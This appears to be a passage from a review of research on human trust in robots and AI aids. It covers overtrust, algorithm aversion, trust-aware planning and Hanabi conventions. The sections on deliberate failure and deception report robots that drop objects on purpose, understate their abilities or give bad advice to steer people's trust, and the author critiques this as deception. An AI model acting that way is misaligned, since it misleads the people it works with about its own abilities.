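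Task difficulty also mattered. Among people who had seen the car succeed, trust in easier tasks differed from trust in the observed task by 1.25 points, compared with 2.43 points for harder tasks. (For the household robot, the paper's text gives 2.0 for easier tasks and 0.5 for harder ones, which contradicts the paper's conclusion, so the two figures have probably been swapped.) This pattern makes sense because a robot that manages a hard task can usually manage an easier one, while success at an easy task is weak evidence about a hard one.

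Seeing a robot fail at an easier task should lead people to expect it to fail at a harder one. One participant who had seen the robot fail to get around a stationary object reasoned that it couldn't follow a moving one. The overall results pointed in this direction but did not reach the paper's 1% threshold for significance.

### Trust as a function of the task

Participants also filled in Muir's questionnaire about their trust in the robot as a whole. Their answers correlated at 0.93 or more with their trust in the robot to do tasks like the ones they had watched, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with their trust in it to do tasks from the other category. A general trust score therefore mostly reflects what the person has just seen the robot do.

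Many mathematical models of trust keep a single number that rises when the robot succeeds and falls when it fails. Suppose a robot has driven neatly around the furniture and then dropped a lemon. Its owner may now trust it to go to the door but not to pick up an egg. A single number has to settle somewhere between the two and will be wrong about both. Soh and colleagues replace it with a function that gives a separate level of trust for each task *x*. In one version,

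trust in task *x* = *S*(*θ* · *z*(*x*))

Here *z*(*x*) is a list of numbers describing the task, and *θ* is a list of the same length that summarises what the person has seen the robot do. The dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and *S* converts the total to a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the first entry in each vector stands for gripping and the second for navigating. After the robot drives neatly but drops the lemon, *θ* might be (−1, 2). Picking up an egg is (1, 0), so the total is −1 and trust is 0.27. Going to the door is (0, 1), so the total is 2 and trust is 0.88. If the robot then picks up an apple, the first entry of *θ* rises, and so does trust in every task that involves gripping.

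In practice, a computer learns the entries from people's ratings and from the words that describe each task, and they don't have such clear meanings. Soh and colleagues tested this model on tasks they had left out of its training. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions of people's trust were off by about 0.17 on average. A model with a single trust number was off by about 0.20 for the household robot and 0.22 for the car, so the improvement is modest. Relying on words also produces odd results. After a demonstration of successful navigation, one of the models predicted that people's trust in the robot to "navigate to the moon" would be 0.83.

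The study measured what people expected, and nobody checked whether the robot could pick up the can. It therefore shows that people generalise in an orderly way, but not whether their expectations are correct.

### Three weeks without a missed meal

People also have to predict how a robot will do on a task from how it has done on that same task before. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, asked 110 people to imagine a 28-day safari holiday during which a robot fed their cat at home. Each day, participants chose between a trip into the jungle and a dull drive to a village, where they could check on the feeding and call for help if it had failed. The cat could survive two and a half days without food.

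Before the trip, participants watched a video in which the robot prepared food either properly or badly. They also read either enthusiastic or disappointed customer reviews. The robot then worked perfectly for three weeks, but failed on three days in a row in the fourth.

| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
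| Average number of checks | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The video had a large effect at first. Trust averaged 6.5 among people who saw the good video and 3.5 among those who saw the bad one. After a week of using the robot, the averages were 7.6 and 6.8. The reviews made less difference at first (5.3 against 4.7), and that difference disappeared within the week.

Neither the video nor the reviews significantly affected how often people checked or whether the cat survived. The death rate was 64% after the good video and 52% after the bad one, so a larger study might have found an effect. After the robot failed, people who had read good reviews trusted it less than other participants did, perhaps because they had expected more of it.

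Ullrich and colleagues call this over-trust, though the ratings alone don't show it. The robot did its job on 25 of the 28 days, so a rating of 7.8 out of 10 is not obviously too high. The mistake was that people checked too rarely. Checking every second day, or 3.5 times a week, would have kept the cat alive whatever happened. Participants came close to this in the first week but then checked less often. Someone can consistently believe that a robot will almost certainly work tomorrow and still check on it, because a dull drive is much less bad than the cat dying.

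The averages also hide differences between people. If everyone had checked on random days at the third week's rate, fewer than half of the cats would have died, so some participants must have checked much less than the average. Participants said they had behaved as they would in real life, but the cat was imaginary, so their reports may not have been accurate.

A robot that brings an older person meals or pills is much like the cat feeder. It may work for months without failing, and the relative who decides whether to check on it is not the person who goes without food or medicine if it fails. Ullrich and colleagues did not test care robots, but if experience with these robots also displaces earlier information, a warning given on the first day will have lost its effect by the time it is needed.

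People can also trust a robot too little. A man with weak hands who sees his robot drop a glass may stop asking it for the plastic cups it handles well, and so lose help he needs.

### Errors that people can learn

The cat feeder failed without any pattern, so its users could only choose how often to check it. Many other machines fail in patterns, and people who learn the pattern can check when a failure is likely. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested which patterns people can learn.

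In the online game, objects of various shapes, sizes and colours pass along an assembly line, and the player decides which are defective. An AI aid called Marvin gives its opinion on each one. Players earn 4 cents for accepting a correct opinion and lose 16 for accepting a wrong one. They can instead press a button that works out the right answer but earns nothing. The game picks the rule for defects at random, so players can't use their own expertise, and the only thing they can learn is when Marvin is wrong. With these payoffs, accepting is worthwhile only if Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right.

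Players did learn as they played. In one game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One player began by overriding Marvin on small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, and learned to override those as well. After another mistake on a red one, the player worked out that colour didn't matter. Most of the player's mistakes came before round 45.

Players earned more when one rule covered all of Marvin's errors, such as "red squares", than when it took two, such as "red squares and small circles". They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, since there were more possible rules to consider. For a given number of features, players did better when a single rule had more conditions, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors being more specific.

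The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. When Marvin was wrong about only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, but always right about the others, players found the rule harder to learn but still learned it. In another condition, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, and the share of players who made the best choice stayed close to half throughout. These players also had less to gain from learning the rule, because accepting Marvin's opinion on an object outside it earned 1 cent on average instead of 4.

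Each condition had only 25 people, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude careless players. The results therefore overstate how well people learn, though the differences between patterns are probably sound.

### When an update makes things worse

A user who has learned where an aid fails can lose money when its makers improve it. Suppose the old Marvin misjudges the 20 small circles in every 100 objects. The new Marvin gets all of those right but misjudges 10 large red squares that the old one got right. Under the game's payoffs, a player would earn the following amounts over 100 objects.

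| Version of the aid | What the player does | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Old, 80% accurate | Accepts everything | $0.00 |
| Old, 80% accurate | Overrides it on small circles | $3.20 |
| New, 90% accurate | Still overrides it on small circles | $1.20 |
| New, 90% accurate | Accepts everything | $2.00 |
| New, 90% accurate | Overrides it on large red squares | $3.60 |

The update halves the number of errors but costs an experienced player $2.00. A newcomer who accepts everything does better than the experienced player, whose knowledge is out of date.

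Bansal and colleagues report seeing this kind of loss with real players in their earlier experiments on the same platform. An update that introduced errors in cases the old version had got right could make the team perform worse, even though the aid had become more accurate. They measure an update's compatibility by the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the example, this is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%.

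They recommend training new versions with a penalty for new errors of this sort, which may mean giving up some accuracy. Developers could also tell users what has changed. In the example, this would help more than any penalty, because a player who knows the new rule earns the most. It works only if the developers know the new pattern and can describe it briefly, which is much easier with red squares than with a system that answers questions on every subject.

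### How far one answer moves a belief

Marvin did only one job, but Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied an AI assistant that did three. In their study, 240 people did three tasks in random order, with ten items in each: checking grammar, planning day trips and answering questions about pictures. They could answer each item themselves or let the AI answer it, and then saw the correct answer and the AI's. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. After every item, participants estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

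The researchers compared these estimates with the ones Bayes' rule would produce. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence. To apply it, they needed to know how firmly each person held their first belief, so they asked in advance how far one right or one wrong answer would shift that belief. Suppose someone starts at 70% and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen seven right answers and three wrong ones. If the AI then gets three out of ten grammar items right, the total is 10 right out of 20, and the belief should fall to 50%.

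Participants moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the benchmark. In this example, that would leave them at 60%, twice the AI's true accuracy. The benchmark is based on people's own forecasts of how they would react, so they also reacted less than they had expected to.

Participants handed more items to the AI when they thought it was more accurate, and fewer when they were confident in themselves. Their initial estimates were also about 8 percentage points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of readiness to trust automation.

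Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, also found that people responded only weakly to an AI's failures. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents whenever it produced the right diagram. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

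If someone cares only about the average payoff, a bid of 27 cents implies a 54% chance of success, and a bid of 21 cents implies 42%. The implied chance fell by 12 points from the group whose tool had succeeded 90% of the time to the group whose tool had succeeded 50% of the time. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and doubts about doing so may have kept all the bids low, but they don't explain why the bids fell so little. A fall in proportion to the tool's record would have taken 27 cents down to 15.

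The experiment also varied whether each participant saw errors on the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. The researchers expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more, because they are more surprising. The average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people respond to how clearly they can see where a tool fails, and both patterns were about equally easy to spot. That explanation fits the results with Marvin, but the experiment did not vary clarity, so it can't confirm the explanation.

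Some people don't adjust to the individual case. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, had 89 people estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a display, see a machine's estimate, and then revise their own. A large gap between the two estimates suggests that one of them is badly wrong, and a person might respond by doubting either the machine or themselves. Some participants did one or the other, but most moved a fixed fraction of the way towards the machine's estimate, however far it was from their own.

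Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. In the three-task experiment, people who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with one about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any such carry-over as a departure from rationality, which seems too strict. The same system did all three tasks, and it is reasonable to treat good work on one as some evidence about another, as the people watching the household robot did. How much to carry over depends on how strongly the system's skills are correlated. In this experiment they weren't correlated at all, but participants had no way of knowing that at the start.

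*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. This expectation is a problem if, as *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues, a system can be very good on average and still hard to use because its reliability is uneven and difficult to infer.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this problem in language models, the systems behind chatbots. People estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, then revised their estimate after seeing its answer to a different question. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments across 79 subjects and types of puzzle. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's estimate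 for the other. When estimates did change, the inference could be badly wrong. For example, one model calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic.

Such inferences can make a more capable model more dangerous to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Users may correctly limit the first model to arithmetic but conclude that the second can do all mathematics. If they give the second model equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it will get a third wrong. It will also give twice as many right answers as the first model, so whether its users are worse off depends on how much a wrong answer harms them.

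To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers trained a program to predict people's judgments and compared its predictions with the answers of eight models from 2023. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well people's expectations matched its answers. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored highest (0.569) when misplaced confidence and misplaced doubt counted equally. It scored lowest when the scoring suited users who need to be 99% sure before they rely on an answer, but the differences were small, with all eight models between 0.379 and 0.392.

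## A table-clearing robot that estimates its partner's trust

A machine can estimate how much a person trusts it and choose its actions accordingly. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) programmed a robot arm to do this while it cleared a table with a human partner.

Three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass stand on the table. The robot reaches for one object at a time. The person sees which one and either lets the robot continue or picks up the object instead. The team scores the following points.

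| | Bottle | Can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping a sealed bottle does no harm, but the can spills and the glass breaks if dropped. When the person steps in, the action earns no reward because the person has to do work that the robot could have done.

### When to let the robot carry on

Suppose the robot has probability *p* of clearing an object successfully. For the glass, letting it try earns 3*p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 9 points on average, which beats the 0 points for stepping in only if *p* is above 75%. For the can, the average is 2*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 4, so *p* has to be above two-thirds. For a bottle, the average is *p*, so a person who wants points should always let the robot try.

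Someone who thinks the robot succeeds 70% of the time should therefore leave the can to it and take the glass. People's choices are also evidence of how much they trust the robot. Someone who takes the glass probably puts the robot's chances of success below 75%, but leaving a bottle alone is consistent with almost any estimate.

### Trust as a hidden state

The robots that rated their own confidence planned with a Markov decision process, which assumes that the robot always knows what situation it is in. The table-clearing robot can see which objects are left but not how much its partner trusts it, so it uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which treats trust as a hidden part of the situation. The robot keeps a probability for each level of trust, here from 1 to 7, and updates them after each observation. Together, these probabilities are called its belief state.

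In a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose trust is either low or high, and the robot starts out treating the two as equally likely. People with low trust step in 80% of the time when the robot reaches for the glass, and people with high trust step in 20% of the time. Out of 100 partners, 40 with low trust and 10 with high trust would step in. Since 40 of those 50 have low trust, the robot raises its estimated probability of low trust from 50% to 80% if its partner steps in.

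The robot's policy gives an action for each combination of remaining objects and belief state. A program finds the best policy by comparing the total points that different policies would earn on average. An action can be worth taking for the points it earns now, for what it reveals about the person's trust, or for how it changes that trust. A bottle is worth only 1 point, but moving it first may be the best choice if that makes the person more willing to leave the glass to the robot.

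### How trust changes

The robot needs one formula for how trust changes after each outcome and another for how trust affects whether people step in. Chen and colleagues estimated both from the responses of 222 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Participants watched a video of the robot reaching for an object, chose whether to step in, and saw what happened. After each object, they answered Muir's four questions about trust on a seven-point scale. The robot always succeeded in one round of data collection and often failed in the other.

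The first formula is linear:

next trust = *a* × current trust + *b* + random variation

Each outcome, such as a success with a bottle or an intervention at the glass, has its own *a* and *b*. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that *a* and *b* are both 0.9 for a success, while *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.8 for a failure. A success then raises trust from 3 to 3.6, but from 6 to only 6.3. A failure lowers it from 3 to 2.6, but from 6 to 4.4.

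In the fitted formulas, trust rose after successes, especially if it had been low, and fell after failures, especially if it had been high. It stayed level or fell slightly when the person stepped in. The limits of the scale may partly explain why the earlier level of trust mattered, since a person at 6 out of 7 has little room to go up.

The second formula converts trust into the person's estimate of the robot's chance of succeeding with a particular object. It then calculates the average score for letting the robot try, and converts that score into the probability that the person will let it. For the glass, an estimate of 75% gives an average score of 0, and the formula predicts that half of people will step in. At 90%, about 14% still will. The formula works less well for bottles. Because a bottle is worth only 1 point, it implies that even people who are certain the robot will succeed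 will step in 27% of the time.

A version of the second formula that ignored trust fitted the data almost as well. Its log-likelihood, a measure of fit on which higher is better, was −156.4, compared with −153.4 for the version with trust. The version with trust has at least three more adjustable numbers, which would improve the fit somewhat even if trust made no difference, so the comparison is rather weak evidence that tracking trust helps to predict what people do.

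### Bottles first

The researchers then tested the robot with 201 people who watched videos online and 20 who worked with a real arm in the laboratory. For half of each group, the robot considered the person's trust when planning, moving the bottles first and leaving the glass until last. For the other half, it ignored trust and started with the glass, the most valuable object.

In the online test, people with the trust-planning robot stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In the laboratory, none of them stepped in for the can, and 71% fewer did so for the glass. Each group had ten people, so two must have stepped in for the glass, compared with seven in the comparison group. Teams with the trust-planning robot scored significantly more points in both tests.

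The robot never failed in either test, so every intervention was a mistake and more trust could only help. The tests therefore don't show whether the robot can keep people from trusting it too much. They also lack a comparison with a robot that always starts with the bottles and doesn't estimate trust. That robot might have done just as well, so the results are better evidence for the order in which the robot cleared the objects than for its estimates of trust.

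### Failing on purpose

Now suppose the robot succeeds with the glass only 60% of the time, and always succeeds with everything else. Letting it try the glass earns 12 × 0.6 − 9 = −1.8 points on average. If its partner trusts it too much to step in, the robot could drop a bottle on purpose to make them more careful. The table shows the average total score in each case.

| What happens | Bottles | Can | Glass | Total |
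|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot moves everything | 3 | 2 | −1.8 | 3.2 |
| Robot drops one bottle on purpose, person takes the glass | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Robot drops one bottle on purpose, person still leaves it the glass | 2 | 2 | −1.8 | 2.2 |
| Robot drops two bottles on purpose, person takes the glass | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Robot drops nothing, person takes the glass | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5.0 |

Dropping one bottle loses 1 point and can save 1.8. Dropping two loses 2 points, which is more than the drops can save. Even one drop is worthwhile on average only if it raises the chance that the person takes the glass by more than 56 percentage points (1 divided by 1.8). It might also make the person step in to move the can, which would lose another 2 points, so the robot should move the can first.

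Chen and colleagues simulated a much worse robot, which failed with the glass 90% of the time, losing an average of 7.8 points per attempt. When this robot couldn't fail on purpose, its best plan was to reach for the glass first, while the person still had little trust in it and was likely to step in.

The researchers then allowed deliberate failures and cut the reward for each bottle to 0.3 points, so dropping all three would lose only 0.9 points. The robot began with the can, partly to test the person's trust. If the person let it carry on, the robot inferred that trust was high and dropped the bottles on purpose to lower it before reaching for the glass. If the person stepped in, the robot had no need to lower their trust and dropped nothing on purpose.

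Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximised trust. Maximising trust can therefore make a team worse off. The two policies also maximised different things, so the gap doesn't show how much the deliberate failures contributed. A better comparison would have been with a robot that maximised points but never failed on purpose. No participant worked with a robot that deliberately dropped anything, and a real person who saw three bottles fall in a row might switch the robot off.

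### Deception and the honest alternative

Chen and colleagues describe the deliberate failures as a way to calibrate trust. The person does end up with a more accurate view of the robot's skill with glasses, and the robot's only goal is the team's score. Still, this seems to be deception, because the robot acts to make the person believe that it can't reliably hold a bottle, which is false. Someone who lives with the robot may keep carrying bottles for months because of that belief.

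The method also depends on the person not knowing about it. If they knew that a dropped bottle meant "take the glass yourself", the drop would be a signal and would deceive nobody. But then a light on the robot's arm could give the same signal without wasting a bottle.

Deception is a greater worry when the robot's goals differ from the person's. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, analysed a robot and a person who set a table together. Each gains a point for every plate on the table but loses points for the effort of carrying plates. If the person knows how little effort carrying takes the robot, the robot carries all four plates, scoring 2.4 to the person's 4. If the person doesn't know, the robot does better by carrying only one plate. A trusting person then concludes that carrying takes the robot over three times as much effort as it does, and fetches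 two plates. The robot's score rises to 2.8 and the person's falls to 2, with three plates on the table instead of four.

The robot's misleading behaviour came from planning around a trusting person, and nobody programmed it to mislead. Losey and Sadigh think the behaviour could be useful for people who rely too much on an assistive robot, though such people could also just be told to do more for themselves.

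Manipulation can also result from a mistaken assumption about people. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that scouts buildings and recommends whether its human partner should wear protective gear. The robot gave bad advice on purpose and kept trust low when its planner modeled distrustful people as doing the opposite of what the robot recommended. The manipulation disappeared when the planner instead modeled them as ignoring the robot and using their own judgment.

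An extra reward for gaining trust early in the mission mostly corrected the problem. When the robot had accurate sensors and a distrustful partner, final trust rose from 0.22 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the mission score fell from −768 to −833.

People who learn that a machine may deceive them can also lose trust in its honest messages. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) studied displays that vehicles use to communicate with other road users. Participants who had heard that the display might be deceptive trusted it less, whether or not it deceived them.

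In the last row of the table above, the robot asks the person to take the glass and the team scores 5 points, one more than the best result with a deliberate failure. Chen and colleagues' robot couldn't do this because the arm couldn't speak and the planner had no action for leaving an object to the person. Deliberate failure was the best plan only because the designers had given the robot so few ways to communicate. Stating a success rate, like the confidence ratings discussed earlier, would also leave the person with a correct view of how well the robot handles bottles.

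The best argument for having the robot fail deliberately is that people will notice a falling bottle even if they ignore a warning. But a robot could get their attention honestly by first trying several times to clear a plastic wine glass. Its real failures would be as vivid as staged ones, and they would be evidence of how well it handles wine glasses rather than bottles.

### Early and late mistakes

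Most robots fail by accident, and their designers want to know how much a failure lowers people's trust. Under the linear formula, a failure lowers trust least early on, when people have little trust to lose. But Chen and colleagues also cite experiments by Desai and colleagues in which early failures led to much lower trust than late ones.

Both can be true because the formula describes the immediate drop, while Desai proposed measuring trust over a whole session, and an early failure has more of the session left to affect. People may also give extra weight to what they see first. In the table-clearing tests, a success with the can or the glass raised trust more when it came early. This may be partly because trust was still low then. The linear formula also gives larger rises from a low starting point, but it doesn't account for timing separately. Chen and colleagues use the greater effect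 of early successes to explain why average trust was similar with both robots, even though people stepped in more often with the one that ignored trust.

### People who have seen an algorithm err

Some people stop using a machine after seeing its mistakes, even though it is better than the alternative. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) demonstrated it in five studies. In the first, 361 people used application data to predict how business students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model did the same task. Before the paid round, some participants saw how 15 of the model's forecasts had turned out, some saw the results of 15 of their own, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus.

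In the paid round, the model was wrong by 22 percentile points on average and the participants by 27. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, including those who had seen it outperform them. They rated their confidence in the model at about 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.1 for people who had not seen its results. Seeing their own errors did not significantly lower participants' confidence in themselves.

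The same thing happened in a task where the model's errors were about half the size of people's. It also happened when participants chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgment can't be the whole explanation. Participants clearly under-relied on the model, because it was the better choice in every study. In the first study, though, this mistake cost them only about $0.40 on average, since the average bonus was $1.78 with the model's forecasts and $1.38 with the participant's own.

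One reason may be that people don't expect a machine to improve. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that people avoided algorithmic advice partly because they assumed that algorithms, unlike humans, can't learn from mistakes. Pointing out that an algorithm can learn reduced the aversion. It is fair to tell people this when it is true, but a robot whose software hasn't changed will make the same mistake again.

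Obvious mistakes also seem to put people off more than subtle ones. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman report four experiments on errors that even people with little expertise can recognise. Participants were put off more by these errors than by equally large ones that were harder to spot. In the two experiments that also tested reactions to a human adviser, people avoided one who made a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm. What looks like a prejudice against machines may therefore be partly a general reaction to obvious mistakes.

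This is hard to reconcile with Anthis and colleagues' finding that failures on simple diagrams lowered people's bids barely more than failures on complex ones. But their participants could see every failure, so the errors on complex diagrams may have been just as obvious as those on simple ones. Anthis and colleagues also cite other experiments in which people preferred an algorithm's judgment to a human's. Algorithm aversion is therefore a common reaction to visible errors rather than a fixed attitude to machines.

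Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

### Apologies, explanations and promises

A robot can also try to win back trust by apologizing after a failure. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a delivery robot rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a success and fell to 57.0 after a failure. An apology only partly restored people's belief in the robot's reliability and skill. The share of participants willing to let the robot try again fell from 90% after one failure to 63% after two.

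Other remedies also become less effective after repeated failures. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) summarises a study by Esterwood and Robert in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored a robot's perceived trustworthiness after three violations. *When Robots Say No* (2025) suggests that the violations may have followed one another too quickly for trust to recover between them. But people who see three failures in a row also have good reason to trust the robot less, and a remedy that completely restored their trust would mislead them.

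*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than when it fails after a simpler attempt to repair trust. The review also says that apologies in which the robot takes the blame work better than denials, and that a denial can be worse than saying nothing.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) found, by contrast, that denial was the best way to prevent a loss of trust, while a long explanation was the best way to repair it after a failure. In one long explanation, the robot said that a smudge on its cameras had confused it and that a staff member had cleaned the lens. If that is true, people have a reason to expect better next time. A denial gives them no such reason, so any trust it preserves is probably misplaced. Studies of repair usually score a strategy by how much trust it restores, so a convincing excuse can score as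 well as fixing the fault.

An explanation can also come before trust is lost. Kox and colleagues gave 82 people a virtual military mission in which a robot left the planned route. Trust stayed stable when the robot explained the change as it happened and fell when it did not. The explanations didn't increase people's reported workload. A robot that changes its plan for a good reason has made no error for people to overlook, so explaining the change just prevents a misunderstanding.

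### Enough trust for the task

In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) argue that researchers focus too much on repairing trust. They propose that teams should aim for enough trust for the task, which they call satisficing. Trust can become insufficient without any failure, for example when a search robot finds injured civilians and its next decision becomes a moral one.

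A team can then raise people's trust, or it can reduce the trust the task requires by giving a person more control. It can also lower trust that is too high, for instance by warning people that the robot may not be able to do the next job. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI advice by adapting the assistance to the user's current level of trust. On the cluttered table, a robot that succeeds with the glass 60% of the time falls short of the 75% it needs. It should hand over the glass and carry on with the bottles, which doesn't require the person to change their opinion of the robot.

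To manage trust during a mission, a robot needs to estimate it without using questionnaires. Webb and Hunt describe an experiment in which 22 people each searched a large room with two robots while the researchers deliberately interrupted communication. Changes in trust were correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. One participant said afterwards, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." But a correlation in 22 people is weak evidence on which to base a robot's behaviour, and people's movements may also differ from the robot's because they are tired or looking at something else.

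It is also unclear who decides how much trust is enough. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner for an automated car that lets designers set requirements for the driver's trust. The researchers tested it on 21 people in a driving simulator. In their example, the driver's trust must never fall below 2 on a seven-point scale and must have at least an even chance of being 6 or more at the end of the trip. Neither requirement depends on how well the car drives. Webb and Hunt allow for lowering trust when a robot's abilities don't suit the task, but a rescue team that badly needs a robot's help will be tempted to raise people's trust instead.

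## Hanabi and Overcooked: capable partners that people find hard to read

People who worked with the table-clearing robot could judge it by whether it dropped things. In many joint tasks, partners also communicate through their moves, and a person who misreads a move can do badly even with a very capable partner. Researchers study this problem with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players may communicate only through their moves.

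### A game of hints

The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. Players build one stack per colour in ascending order and score a point for each card that fits, up to 25. They can see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight hint tokens to point out every card of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. Discarding earns a token back. The third card that doesn't fit ends the game. Both players share the score, so neither has a reason to mislead the other.

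Suppose the red stack has reached 1, and a player learns from a partner's hint that exactly one of their cards is red. The deck has ten red cards: three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. If the only red card the player can see is the 1 on the table, nine remain, and only the two 2s can be played next. Taken literally, the hint means the card has a 22% chance of being playable. Experienced players may still play it at once, because a partner is unlikely to use a hint token on a useless card. "A colour hint means play this" is a convention, a shared habit that gives a move more meaning than its literal content. Conventions are one part of the shared mental models described earlier.

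In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measured how much players get from hints beyond their literal meaning. For every card played, they calculated the chance that it would fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards, and compared this prediction with what happened.

| The person's partner | Predicted failures | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 31.4% | 5.3% |
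| Full (AI) | 38.5% | 14.4% |
| Intentional (AI) | 37.9% | 17.6% |
| Outer (AI) | 40.6% | 34.4% |

The human pairs came from a website whose community publishes and teaches conventions, so they were probably unusually good at this. The other three rows are easier to compare because the original experiment randomly assigned one of the three agents to each game. Full and Intentional choose hints to prompt particular actions from the person, whereas Outer chooses hints that carry a lot of information. Two people made more than half of the plays in these rows, but Outer also did worst among people who had played with more than one agent.

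Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the person's whole hand than the other agents' hints (39% compared with about 36%). But people seem to have read them as instructions to play the cards Outer pointed out, and only 44% of those cards were playable, compared with 57% for Full and 59% for Intentional. When people played a card straight after a hint, the play failed 31% of the time with Outer and about 8% of the time with the other two.

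In Hanabi, people sometimes play a card that no hint has pointed to. Based on the literal content of the hints, 69% of these plays in human pairs should have failed, but only 22% did. With AI partners, the predicted failure rate was 72% and the actual rate was 84%. The players may have been following conventions that the agents didn't share, in which case they would have done better to read the hints literally.

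### How self-play produces private codes

Many of the strongest Hanabi agents learn by self-play. A program plays repeatedly with a copy of itself, and training makes moves that lead to high scores more likely. If a "blue" hint happens to come before the partner plays its leftmost card, and the card fits, both copies become slightly more likely to repeat the pattern. Eventually "blue" may mean "play your leftmost card". *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives this as an example of a convention that such agents learn. It scores just as high as a code that makes sense to outsiders, so training doesn't favor the code that outsiders would understand.

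The drawback appears when the partner changes. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) collected average scores from earlier papers. Conditions varied between those papers, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

| Learned agent | With a copy of itself | With AI partners it had not trained with | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | – |
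| SAD, also trained to predict which cards are playable | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) introduced the agent in the last row, which was meant to work with unfamiliar partners. During training, the software shuffles the colours for one of the two players at the start of each game. One player's blue may then be the other's green, so the players can't rely on a code that depends on a particular colour.

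Other conventions remain after the shuffling. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), Other-Play agents tend to hint a card's number to mean "play this". Another agent in the paper, trained with a bonus for colour hints, mostly uses colours. Someone who knew about either habit could make sense of it, but a player who expects one can easily misread the other.

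### Similar scores, different trust

Siu and colleagues tested Other-Play with 29 people, most of whom considered themselves experienced players. Each person played three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, a program whose hand-written rules follow common human conventions. Participants didn't know which partner was which.

The scores did not differ significantly. But when participants compared their two partners at the end, they preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also thought it was the better player. One participant said of Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

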